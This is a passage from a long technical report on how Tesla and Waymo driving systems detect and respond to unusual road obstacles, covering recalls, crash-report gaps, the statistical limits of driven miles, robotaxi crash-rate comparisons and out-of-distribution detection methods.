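The fridge in van Dijk and de Croon's picture was in plain view, but MonoDepth misinterpreted the image. A system that checks images for glare or haze would have found nothing wrong and given no warning. Tesla could therefore fix the alleged defect completely without making FSD any better at detecting a fridge.

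The investigation is more relevant to objects that blend into the road, such as a strip of grey tyre, because fog makes these even harder to distinguish. It also shows what can happen when drivers have to catch a camera's mistakes without being told about them. NHTSA says the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have realized that FSD could no longer respond to hazards, or that they had to intervene. Fog at least gives drivers a clue that the system may be impaired, but on a clear day nothing suggests that the car is about to fail to respond to a ladder ahead.

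Teslas on Autopilot have also hit stopped emergency vehicles. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, beginning with 11 crashes at scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones. Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023, although it disagreed with the agency's analysis. The remedy was meant to improve drivers' supervision, not the detection of parked vehicles. It made alerts more prominent and allowed the car to suspend a driver's use of automatic steering for repeated inattention. In April 2024 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, citing crashes that had happened since.

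Digital Trends reported that a Tesla drove through a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, in October 2026 and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Cones, flares and emergency lights marked the closure. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD switched on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, so the crash is weak evidence about the system.

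### Waymo's utility pole, chains and gates

Waymo's robotaxis use lidar, radar and detailed maps as well as cameras. Their recall record shows that a car can hit something it has detected.

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions. The map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface. The car's perception system gave the pole a "low damage score". The pole stood in the car's intended path, and there was nothing near it that the car would have avoided anyway.

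Waymo does not define the damage score, but the score presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do. Without such an estimate, a car would stop for every leaf and plastic bag. The car should drive on if a collision is estimated to do less harm than stopping, even when the object is certainly there. If the score is wrong, a car can hit an object that it has located perfectly. Waymo changed the software and the map, and recalled all 672 vehicles then able to drive without a human driver.

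In *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on a vehicle safety blog, the writer asks how a low damage score for utility poles could have passed peer review, simulation and road testing. The writer suspects that the car would have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that it crashed because it was pulling over near a pole. If so, a test in which the car only drove past poles could have produced perfect results.

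The second recall concerned objects that hang across the road without touching it. Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo's cars had 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which caused an injury. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to the system's response. This explanation is so broad that the software might have located a chain at the wrong distance, detected too little of it to treat it as a barrier, or detected it properly and driven on. Waymo does not say which of these happened in each collision.

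Thin chains are hard to detect with lidar as well as with cameras. If neighbouring rows of laser beams are 0.2° apart, a row is certain to hit a horizontal chain 2 cm thick only if the chain is within about 6 m. This could explain a collision at moderate speed, but not one at walking pace, when the car can stop within about a metre. The recall report does not give the speeds.

Waymo had installed the updated software on all its cars by 26 December 2024. The company says the update significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing how many chains and gates the cars encountered. The update did not eliminate them. In April 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped behind a car at a closed gate arm, which rose to let that car through. The Waymo and the arm then collided, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-10561*, a copy of the company's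 crash report on a site that tracks robotaxis. Because the arm opens and closes, the Waymo may have detected it but misjudged its timing.

A collision in Los Angeles three months later is easier to interpret. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11467* describes a Waymo that stopped for a closed barrier arm at the entrance to a parking lot, then moved forward and touched it at 2 mph. The car must have detected something, because it stopped. It may then have lost track of the arm or wrongly classified the way as clear.

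NHTSA opened its own inquiry into Waymo in May 2024, covering collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles as well as apparent traffic violations. It eventually had 367 reports, 109 of them about crashes, one of which caused an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. The agency closed the inquiry in July 2025, and EVMagz gives the two recalls as key reasons. EVMagz also quotes the agency as saying that some of the collisions were with "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

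An earlier recall involved a familiar object in an unfamiliar arrangement. In December 2023, a Waymo vehicle in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that another vehicle was towing backwards. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, Waymo identified the safety risk as an incorrect prediction of another vehicle's future motion. A pickup facing backwards looks like an oncoming or parked vehicle, but it moves with the tow truck. Neither lidar nor a perfect depth map would show where the pickup will go next.

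### Flooded roads and closed freeways

In 2026 Waymo recalled its cars over floodwater, a hazard that barely stands out from the road. On 20 April, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. This is among the clearest public examples of a wrong response rather than a failure to detect a hazard, because Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car had detected the flood.

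As an interim remedy, Waymo stopped the 3,791 vehicles from driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This narrowed their operational design domain, which works for floods because weather forecasts and maps give advance warning.

The freeway recall began with six events in Phoenix, in which Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Five of these happened on 19 April. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the events to the cars failing to recognize the construction zone, prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards, or both.

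The cars drove between the cones, so they may well have detected each one, but they failed to treat the whole row as a barrier. The gaps were empty, so an accurate depth map or occupancy network would have marked them as free space. Extra distance sensors therefore cannot solve this problem, although they may still prevent many other crashes.

The clustering of these events shows another difference from human drivers. One inattentive person might miss a closure sign, but all the cars in a robotaxi fleet run much the same software, so if it misinterprets a closure, one car after another can make the same mistake until the company intervenes. The same could happen with an unusual obstacle, though most loose debris does not stay on the road long enough for seven cars to reach it.

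In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software to recognize construction zones better and slow down when they might be in one. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The update evidently did not cover every case. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and Waymo halted freeway driving nationwide, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported. Waymo then filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, for which it was still developing a remedy. It said these events had caused no collisions or injuries.

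On the same day, Waymo filed a recall over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly blocked the officer from view. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for the signals. A car has to keep track of an officer even when its sensors temporarily can't detect them.

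Waymo's two November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, more than six times as many as the utility pole recall, mostly because its fleet had grown. Each recall counts every vehicle with the faulty software, not just those that crashed, and the utility pole recall resulted from a single collision.

### Tesla's robotaxis and the chains

Tesla's robotaxis use an automated driving system, not the supervised version of FSD. Most are ordinary Model Y cars, but Tesla also began commercial service with the Cybercab in September 2026. The Cybercab has no manual controls, which is one subject of NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

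Two of the Model Ys have hit chains. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-11687* (2026) describes how a car in Austin, with a safety monitor and a passenger on board, turned left into a parking lot and hit a metal chain at 6 mph in September 2025. In May 2026, a car in Dallas turned right into a parking lot and hit a "thin metal chain" across the entrance at 5 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15399* (2026). The first collision was reported at 01:25 and the second at 14:19, so darkness alone does not explain both.

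At 5 mph, a car with a half-second delay that brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within about 1.5 m, so the Dallas car did not need to detect the chain from far away. The car may have missed the chain completely, but a distance error would produce the same result. If the chain hangs 0.8 m above the ground and the camera sits at 1.5 m, a network that treats the chain's lower edge as a ground contact point will estimate more than twice the true distance. A car that starts to react when the chain seems 1.5 m away is actually 0.7 m from it. The car travels 1.1 m before the brakes act, so it hits the chain without slowing down.

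Tesla's software might also have detected the chain at the right distance and judged it harmless. Nothing in the reports shows which of these explanations is correct. According to the reports, both cars were within their operational design domain, so Tesla had not excluded the places where the chains hung.

Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) points out that the two collisions involved the same object and nearly the same manoeuvre, eight months apart. If they had the same cause, this suggests that Tesla had not fixed the problem in between. The two collisions don't show whether Tesla's cars handle chains worse than Waymo's. Waymo recorded many more collisions, but with a much larger fleet, and neither company has published how often its cars successfully stop for chains.

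### The Austin bollards

In August 2026 a passenger filmed a Tesla robotaxi turning into an area in Austin that was closed off by flexible plastic bollards. Potter's *Tesla Robotaxi Pushes Through Austin Bollards* describes how the car stopped at the posts, inched forward, paused and crept forward again before pushing through them. According to TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards*, the car also backed up. The driver's seat was empty, and no one was hurt.

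The car's hesitation suggests that it had detected something there but then responded wrongly, because a car that had mistaken the bollards for empty road would have had little reason to stop in front of them. It might also have stopped because its planned route did not fit the street, in which case the video is weaker evidence that it detected the bollards. TechRadar suspects a mapping problem, because the posts had been there since at least February 2024, and notes that a remote operator might have approved the manoeuvre.

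Driving through the posts was wrong even if the software correctly predicted that they would bend, because they marked an area closed to traffic. As with Waymo's cones, the software had to identify the barrier's purpose as well as predict whether hitting it would cause damage.

In three other crashes, Tesla robotaxis hit a metal fence, a construction barricade and a hidden tree stump while remote human operators were driving. These crashes are evidence about remote driving, so they do not show whether Tesla's software could have detected the unusual obstacles.

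### Braking for nothing

Drivers can also be harmed when a car reacts to an obstacle that isn't there. After hundreds of complaints, NHTSA opened an inquiry into unexpected braking in Teslas in February 2022 and closed it in July 2026. Closing the inquiry did not establish how often cars brake for no reason, and complaints are a poor measure because many drivers never file one.

The agency is still interested in false alarms. In its July 2026 request, it asks Tesla about every update since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether each one also caused more misses. A developer may accept more misses in exchange for a smoother ride. The agency also asks why Tesla changed the colour of an alert about degraded visibility from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

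Two fatal crashes in October 2025 show how hard it is to identify a false alarm afterwards. Both involved a 2020 Tesla Model 3 that had stopped on a freeway with driver assistance active. A truck hit one from behind in Florida, and a pickup hit the other in Arizona. OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026) mentions false braking, a medical emergency and a sleeping driver as possible causes. Tesla redacted the software version and its account of what happened, so the public record doesn't show why the cars stopped.

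### What the crash reports leave out

Until May 2026, Tesla redacted the narrative in all its robotaxi crash reports. It was the only operator to do so, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. The 17 narratives it then released were mostly favourable to the company, since other drivers had caused most of the crashes. They also revealed the first two collisions under remote control, which Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes. In one of these, the car hit a fence, and without the narrative a reader would have had good reason to blame the software.

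The coded fields are a poor substitute for the narratives. Both metal chains appear as "Other Fixed Object", so a search of that field would not separate them from walls or posts. Some entries are also wrong. When Tesla resubmitted the Austin chain report in March 2026, it mistakenly recorded an airbag deployment and a tow, which it later corrected. In another report, from June 2026, the narrative describes an SUV reversing into a stopped Tesla, but a coded field lists the Tesla as backing up.

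Crash records omit many relevant events. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes with FSD engaged. Near misses are an even larger gap, because if FSD fails to detect a mattress and the driver steers round it, there is no crash to report. The records therefore probably understate detection failures more for supervised cars than for driverless ones, which have no one at the wheel to compensate for such failures.

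The published reports also have no field for the car's depth estimate or for when it first detected the object. They give the car's speed, its manoeuvre, the weather and whether the airbags deployed. This may be why no case in the table is a confirmed distance error. To distinguish a distance error from a failure to detect the object, investigators would need the car's internal data, which the NTSB had for the Tempe crash.

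No known public case matches the missing-shadow failure. The Williston trailer was pale and hung above the road, but the NTSB explained the crash in terms of crossing traffic. The chains did not touch the ground where the cars hit them, but nobody outside the companies knows how the software processed them. Engadget mentions a Tesla robotaxi that hit a dog, which survived. The dog had run into the street, so the car may have detected it but been unable to stop in time.

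An investigator would need the camera images and the network's depth map to identify this failure in a real crash. They could then rerun the network on the same images, with a dark band added under the object, to see whether the missing shadow had mattered. Public reports contain neither the images nor the depth maps, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that this failure does not happen on real roads.

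## Can miles driven show that rare obstacles are handled?

Companies that run self-driving cars often cite how many miles their cars have driven. A long record with few crashes is evidence of safety, and it reflects how the whole car performs on real roads. How much it shows about rare obstacles, such as a fridge on the road or a hanging chain, depends on how often the cars encounter them and whether anyone would notice if a car failed to detect one.

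### Three divided by the miles

Suppose a fleet drives $n$ miles without a certain failure, such as hitting debris. If the failure has the same small chance $p$ on every mile, the chance of a clean record is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

This falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3, so $3/n$ is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, driving 300 million miles without a failure gives a bound of one failure per 100 million miles. The true rate could be much lower, but those miles alone can't show that.

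In *Driving to safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organization RAND applied the same formula to human crash rates. They then asked how many miles a fleet needs if it has some failures.

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, given no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
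| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. A larger improvement takes fewer miles to detect.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. They concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety before release just by driving test miles. Waymo now drives over 4 million miles a week, more than nine times as many as that fleet would. At that pace, 11 billion miles would still take about 50 years.

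### Whose miles count?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the first figure in the table. But the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars, two of them before July 2026, and says that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any. If those two count as failures, the upper bound rises from $3/n$ to about $6.3/n$, or 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about twice the human death rate in the table. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

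Tesla has far more miles, but a human supervised nearly all of them.

| Fleet | Miles | Up to | Human supervision in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless | 271.3 million | June 2026 | None |
| Tesla, supervised FSD | 13 billion | August 2026 | Driver |
| Tesla robotaxi, paid rides | 2.4 million | June 2026 | In some cars |
| Tesla, unsupervised | About 1 million | September 2026 | None |

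In *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles*, Juurikas (2026) relays the paid mileage from Tesla's report to shareholders and notes that the San Francisco Bay Area service still uses safety drivers. The supervised and unsupervised totals are less certain because they come from two blog posts by Basenor, a vendor, titled *Tesla FSD Hits 13 Billion Miles as User Base Reaches 1.5 Million* (2026) and *Tesla AI VP Ashok Elluswamy* (2026).

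Thirteen billion miles is more than any figure in Kalra and Paddock's table, but the crash rate over supervised miles depends on both the software and the driver. Suppose the software fails to respond to debris once per million miles, and drivers prevent a crash in 99 of every 100 cases. The record would show one crash per 100 million miles. Without drivers, cars running the same software would crash 100 times as often.

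According to Electrek, Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla needed about 10 billion miles of driving data for safe unsupervised driving, up from an earlier figure of 6 billion. Tesla has since passed 10 billion miles. That may be a sensible target for collecting training data, but reaching it does not show that the software can drive safely without supervision.

### A thousand kinds of obstacle

Even driverless miles provide little evidence about how a car handles any one rare obstacle. If a fleet's cars meet a certain kind of obstacle once per billion miles on average and fail to detect it every time, the fleet still has a 76% chance of driving 271 million miles without such a failure.

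Test driving would reveal a larger share of rare obstacles if there were only a few kinds. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average. The first car can meet 100 kinds of surprise, each once per 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing it meets every kind about ten times, and with luck its developers fix them all. The second can meet 100,000 kinds, each once per 100 billion miles. The same test reveals about 1% of them, and fixing those increases the average distance between surprises only from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

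The second car faces what Koopman calls a heavy tail, in which each rare event is negligible on its own but such events are common overall. His position paper, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), warns that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might not work against such a tail. A fleet can still measure its overall failure rate, since the second car has about 1,000 surprises in its billion miles, which is plenty for an estimate. But those miles can't support a claim that the developers have found and fixed most of the causes.

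Suppose, in a milder case, that there are 1,000 kinds of unusual obstacle and that a fleet meets each kind once per billion miles on average. After 220 million miles, roughly what Waymo had driven by March 2026, the fleet would have met each kind an average of 0.22 times, for about 220 encounters in total. The chance that it had not met a given kind would be $e^{-0.22}$, or about 80%, so on average it would have met only about 197 of the 1,000 kinds.

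| Times met | Expected number of kinds | Encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 802.5 | 0 |
| Once | 176.6 | 176.6 |
| Twice | 19.4 | 38.8 |
| Three times or more | 1.5 | 4.6 |

Because all the kinds are equally common, about 80% of the next encounters will be with a kind that is new to the fleet. That share would still be 37% after a billion miles and would fall to 5% only after 3 billion miles, which is the rule of three applied to each kind.

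In reality nobody knows how many kinds exist, but the share of new ones can be estimated without that number. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. Here it gives

$$\frac{176.6}{220} = \frac{1000 \times 0.22\,e^{-0.22}}{1000 \times 0.22} = e^{-0.22} \approx 0.80$$

The log alone therefore gives the right answer. The method also works when some kinds are more common than others. If a fleet meets a kind $\lambda$ times on average over some distance, it meets that kind exactly once with probability $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$. It misses the kind entirely with probability $e^{-\lambda}$, and would then meet it $\lambda$ times on average over the next equal distance. Multiplying these also gives $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$, so the number of kinds seen once predicts the number of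 encounters with unseen kinds over that next distance. With a log of this size, the estimate would usually be within about 8 percentage points of the truth.

A company could easily misread the result, though. If the count also included ten common kinds, such as tyre scraps and cardboard boxes, each turning up once per million miles, they would add 2,200 encounters and the estimated share of new kinds would fall from 80% to 7%. Yet the fleet would still meet an obstacle of a new kind every 1.25 million miles, or about three a week at 4 million miles a week. Dividing the number of kinds seen once by miles instead of encounters avoids this mistake.

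The answer also depends on what counts as one kind of obstacle. Almost every encounter is new if a ladder in a slightly different position is a new kind, but almost none is if everything counts as "debris". Obstacles should be grouped by whether the car's software handles them alike, which people may not be able to judge from photographs. For example, MonoDepth handled the same fridge quite differently with and without a dark shadow.

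### What if the car generalizes?

A car doesn't need to have encountered a kind of obstacle to stop for it. Human drivers brake for things they have never seen. If a system generalizes well, the 803 kinds of obstacle in the example that it never encountered may be harmless.

What matters then is the miss rate on first encounters. If the fleet meets new kinds at a rate $u$ per mile and misses a share $m$ of them, it misses new kinds at a rate

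$$u \times m$$

If one new kind of obstacle turns up every 1.25 million miles, a car that misses 10% of new kinds will miss one every 12.5 million miles on average, while a car that misses 0.1% will miss one every 1.25 billion miles. The number of kinds not yet encountered is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether the car is safe.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats every kind of obstacle the car hasn't met as a danger. Koopman's examples avoid this objection by counting only unsafe surprises, but they assume how many there are rather than measuring it. His *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* uses an even broader definition, under which any mistake by the car shows that it met something under-represented in its training, unless equipment is defective. This definition can explain a mistake afterwards, but it doesn't help predict how many there will be. His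 more useful point is that ordinary things can combine in unfamiliar ways. For example, a stop sign on a fixed pole and one in a construction worker's hand look similar but require different behaviour.

A company could measure the first-encounter miss rate from its logs. It would have to define the kinds of obstacle in advance, keep the software fixed and find the first encounter with each kind. To separate misses, distance errors and wrong responses, it would record for each encounter when the car detected the object, how far away the car estimated it to be and how the car responded.

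Even a perfect result would leave a fair amount of doubt. If the car handled all 197 first encounters, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.5% on its miss rate, or one miss every 82 million miles at the example's rate of new kinds. This bound is also an average over all kinds. If only 10 of the 197 objects had no visible contact shadow, the car could handle all 10 and still miss about a quarter of all such objects.

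### Misses that nobody logs

The larger problem is that a system can't log a miss if it never registers the object. Suppose the car encountered 197 new kinds of object and missed 20 of them without hitting anything, perhaps because they lay just outside its path. Its log would contain 177 first encounters and no misses, giving an upper bound of 1.7% on the miss rate, when the true rate was 10%. The Good–Turing calculation would also leave out the missed kinds, so it would estimate only how often the car will encounter new kinds of object that it can detect.

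Robotaxi companies also employ remote staff to help cars in confusing situations, and Koopman thinks the technology is not yet viable for general use without them. But this safeguard depends on the car detecting that it needs help, and he warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident about unfamiliar input. If the depth map shows clear road where there is a fridge, nothing would prompt the car to request help.

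To find such misses, a company needs a record that doesn't depend on the system being checked. Software could re-examine earlier frames once the car is closer and the object is easier to detect, or compare the camera's output with lidar data. People could review random stretches of video, but in the example the fleet meets an unusual obstacle only once per million miles, so reviewing 1% of 220 million miles would turn up about two encounters.

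If the driver of a supervised car swerves where the software planned to continue straight, the software may have missed an obstacle. Tesla's 13 billion supervised miles could therefore provide more evidence of missed obstacles than a much smaller number of driverless miles, provided that the company can distinguish those swerves from takeovers for other reasons.

Capture–recapture, a method wildlife researchers use to count animals, can estimate how many objects two independent detectors both missed. If a camera system finds $A$ objects, a lidar system finds $B$, and $C$ of these are found by both, the estimated total is $AB/C$. Suppose each system finds 900 of 1,000 obstacles, and 810 are found by both. The estimate is 1,000, which is correct. But if both systems tend to miss the same small, dark objects, the overlap might be 850. The estimated total is then 953. Together the systems have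 found 950 objects, so the estimate implies that they missed only 3, when they actually missed 50.

### Do robotaxis crash less than people?

Waymo's cars evidently crash much less than human drivers in the places where they operate. The largest peer-reviewed comparison on Waymo's list of publications, by Kristofer Kusano of Waymo and his colleagues, covers 56.7 million driverless miles and appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They compared the crashes Waymo reported to NHTSA with police records from the same areas, using only passenger vehicles on surface streets. They weighted the human figures to match the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

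According to the summary in eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that injury crashes involving only one vehicle also fell significantly.

Waymo's website applies the same methods to all 271.3 million miles.

| Crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
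|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

These are a company's figures about its own product, but the underlying crash reports are public, and independent research also found fewer crashes. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, published a study covering about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars also rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often.

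Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a comparison over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Against newer human-driven cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This measure is less relevant to debris because it counts claims by other people, and a robotaxi that hits a loose mattress may damage only itself.

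The best evidence about obstacles is probably the number of single-vehicle injury crashes. Human drivers would have had 72 of these over the distance Waymo's cars drove, while Waymo's cars had 2. The cars may still miss some obstacles on city streets, but hitting them has seldom hurt anyone.

The large overall reduction doesn't show that the cars are good at detecting unusual obstacles, since people also crash alone because they are drunk, speeding or distracted. If unusual obstacles caused 2% of human crashes of this type, they would account for 1.4 of the 72. If Waymo were three times worse than people at handling them, it would be expected to have about 4 such crashes, but would still have 2 or fewer about one time in five.

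Injury statistics also leave out most of the failures that would help show whether cars can handle rare obstacles. The collisions with chains and gates behind Waymo's 2025 recall don't appear in the injury figures because nobody was hurt. Tesla has limited the operating hours of its Austin robotaxis because of low-contrast obstacles, a weakness that would hardly show up in crash statistics. When asked why the robotaxis stop at 11 p.m., Musk said the company was "trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark", according to the Los Angeles Times.

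*Where ADS Crashes Differ* looks for such weaknesses in another way, by comparing the mix of crash types between driverless and human-driven cars. This requires no mileage data, so it includes every company that reports crashes. Suppose 5 of every 100 human crashes involve an object in the road. If a robotaxi halves those and cuts all others by 90%, 2.5 of its 12 remaining crashes involve an object, or 21%. The larger share would show that the robotaxi improved least on object crashes, although it would still hit fewer objects than people do.

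### Disputes over the statistics

Some disputes about Waymo's figures matter little. Its injury benchmark assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported to police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, but Waymo's rate is still 74% below that.

The choice of roads matters more. Waymo excludes freeways, where high speed makes debris hard to detect in time, because it has driven too few miles on them. Its cities also get little or no snow, and its benchmark does not adjust for time of day. Experts told the Los Angeles Times that robotaxi data so far reflect limited operating conditions. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman treats a reduction in overall harm as only the starting point for judging whether a car is safe enough.

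Tesla's comparison has more serious flaws. The company reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with supervised FSD, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. Electrek notes that Tesla counts crashes differently from the NHTSA data behind the human figure. Particle News adds that drivers use FSD more on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile. A human was also supervising the software, so even a matched comparison would not show how it drives alone.

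Tesla's robotaxis in Austin have a reported crash rate about five times that of Waymo's in Phoenix. Tesla reported 14 crashes to regulators over about 800,000 miles, according to Particle News, or 17.5 per million miles. ABC15's *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* gives 3.43 per million for Waymo, also from federal crash data. The reports include minor contacts and crashes that other drivers caused, and Phoenix streets may be easier to drive, but 14 crashes is too many for chance alone to explain the gap.

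In July 2026, however, Tesla claimed "0 notable incidents" in over 380,000 robotaxi miles, as quoted in Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Miles* (2026). Both claims may be true, since they cover different miles and "notable" could exclude incidents like the 5 mph collision with a chain in Dallas. Even taken at face value, Tesla's claim is weak because, by the rule of three, it is consistent with up to 7.9 notable incidents per million miles, almost twice the rate of police-reportable crashes among human drivers in the IIHS study.

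### After an update, or in a new city

All these calculations assume that the car stays the same, but developers regularly change its software. Kalra and Paddock point out that improvements made during testing may require even more miles, because the earlier miles tested a different system.

Resetting the mileage count to zero after each update would be too strict. If Waymo drove one release 24 million miles over six weeks without a certain failure, those miles would support an upper bound of only one failure per 8 million miles, however good Waymo's earlier record. Waymo pools the miles of all its releases, which it says is common in safety research and gives more statistical power. But a pooled rate changes very slowly. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes for a week, it would add about 3 crashes to the roughly 180 already recorded, and the overall rate would rise from 0.67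 to 0.68 per million miles.

Recordings can preserve some of the evidence. A developer can run a new network on the stored sensor data from every unusual obstacle the fleet has met and check that it still detects each one. This works for testing detection and distance estimation, but less well for testing the car's response, because a recording doesn't change when the car brakes.

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn of software testers' "pesticide paradox", in which a system debugged until it passes a set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find. Once developers have trained a network on a recorded obstacle, detecting that obstacle no longer shows that the network can handle something new. If they kept 50 of the example's 197 kinds out of training, a perfect score on those 50 would only put an upper limit of about 6% on the miss rate. Extra training also does not always fix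 a known problem. Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

The same questions apply to new hardware. Waymo has begun introducing a new vehicle, the Ojai. If its cameras are mounted at a different height, they will record the same obstacle from a different angle.

The same car meets different obstacles in a new city. Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta by June 2026 without a serious-injury crash, which its website shows as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a car no safer than they are would have a 15% chance of having none. When insurers have little local data, they often combine it with data from elsewhere and give the local data more weight as it accumulates. That is reasonable for ordinary crashes, which happen in much the same way everywhere.

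Evidence about unusual obstacles may not carry over so well to new places. The Good–Turing estimate predicts how often a fleet will meet new kinds of obstacle only if the fleet keeps driving in the same sort of places. Koopman's examples of local customs include "parking chairs", which people in Pittsburgh leave in the street to reserve a parking space. A fleet could drive for years in Phoenix without meeting one, then find several in its first week in Pittsburgh.

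## How well do current methods find unknown objects on the road?

A fleet can keep encountering new kinds of obstacles for years, so developers can't train a network on every one. Researchers have instead tried to make networks flag anything unlike their training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. Most methods give each pixel or lidar point an anomaly score and raise an alarm where the score exceeds a threshold. They differ mainly in how they calculate the score.

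### Low confidence and high energy

A segmentation network sorts every pixel or lidar point into one of $K$ known classes, such as road, car or pedestrian. It computes a number $f_i$, called a logit, for each class and turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

The simplest anomaly score is one minus the largest probability the network assigns to any class. If the network gives part of a mattress a 40% probability of being road, 35% car and 25% pedestrian, the score is 0.60. Asphalt with a 99% probability of being road scores 0.01.

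But the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10, 4 and 4 give a top probability of 99.5%, and so do logits of 4, −2 and −2, although the network's response was much weaker in the second case. The energy score keeps that information:

$$E = -\log\sum_i e^{f_i}$$

The energy is about −10 in the first case and −4 in the second, and the higher value suggests something unfamiliar.

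Neither score helps when a network assigns an unknown object to a known class with high confidence. Nekrasov and colleagues adapted several confidence methods to their STU lidar data and found that networks tended to make this error. An armchair classified as road with high confidence gets the same low anomaly score as the road.

### Training on invented obstacles

A network can also learn from artificial examples of the unknown. Li and colleagues make theirs out of ordinary lidar scans. They pick a random patch of road, generate a smooth field of random bumps over it, raise the points where the field is highest and label the largest resulting lump as unknown. Their network has $K$ extra outputs for unknown things, and the anomaly score compares all the outputs with the known ones:

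$$S = \log\frac{\sum_{\text{all } 2K} e^{f_i}}{\sum_{\text{known } K} e^{f_i}}$$

This value is close to zero when the known classes dominate, and it grows with the extra outputs. The network multiplies it by a learned weight to correct for scans having far more points on road than on, say, bicycles.

In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to camera images. An image generator paints unusual objects, such as a penguin, into street scenes. A second network checks that the object appears in the image and draws a box around it. Finally, they retrain an ordinary object detector with one additional class for all unknown objects.

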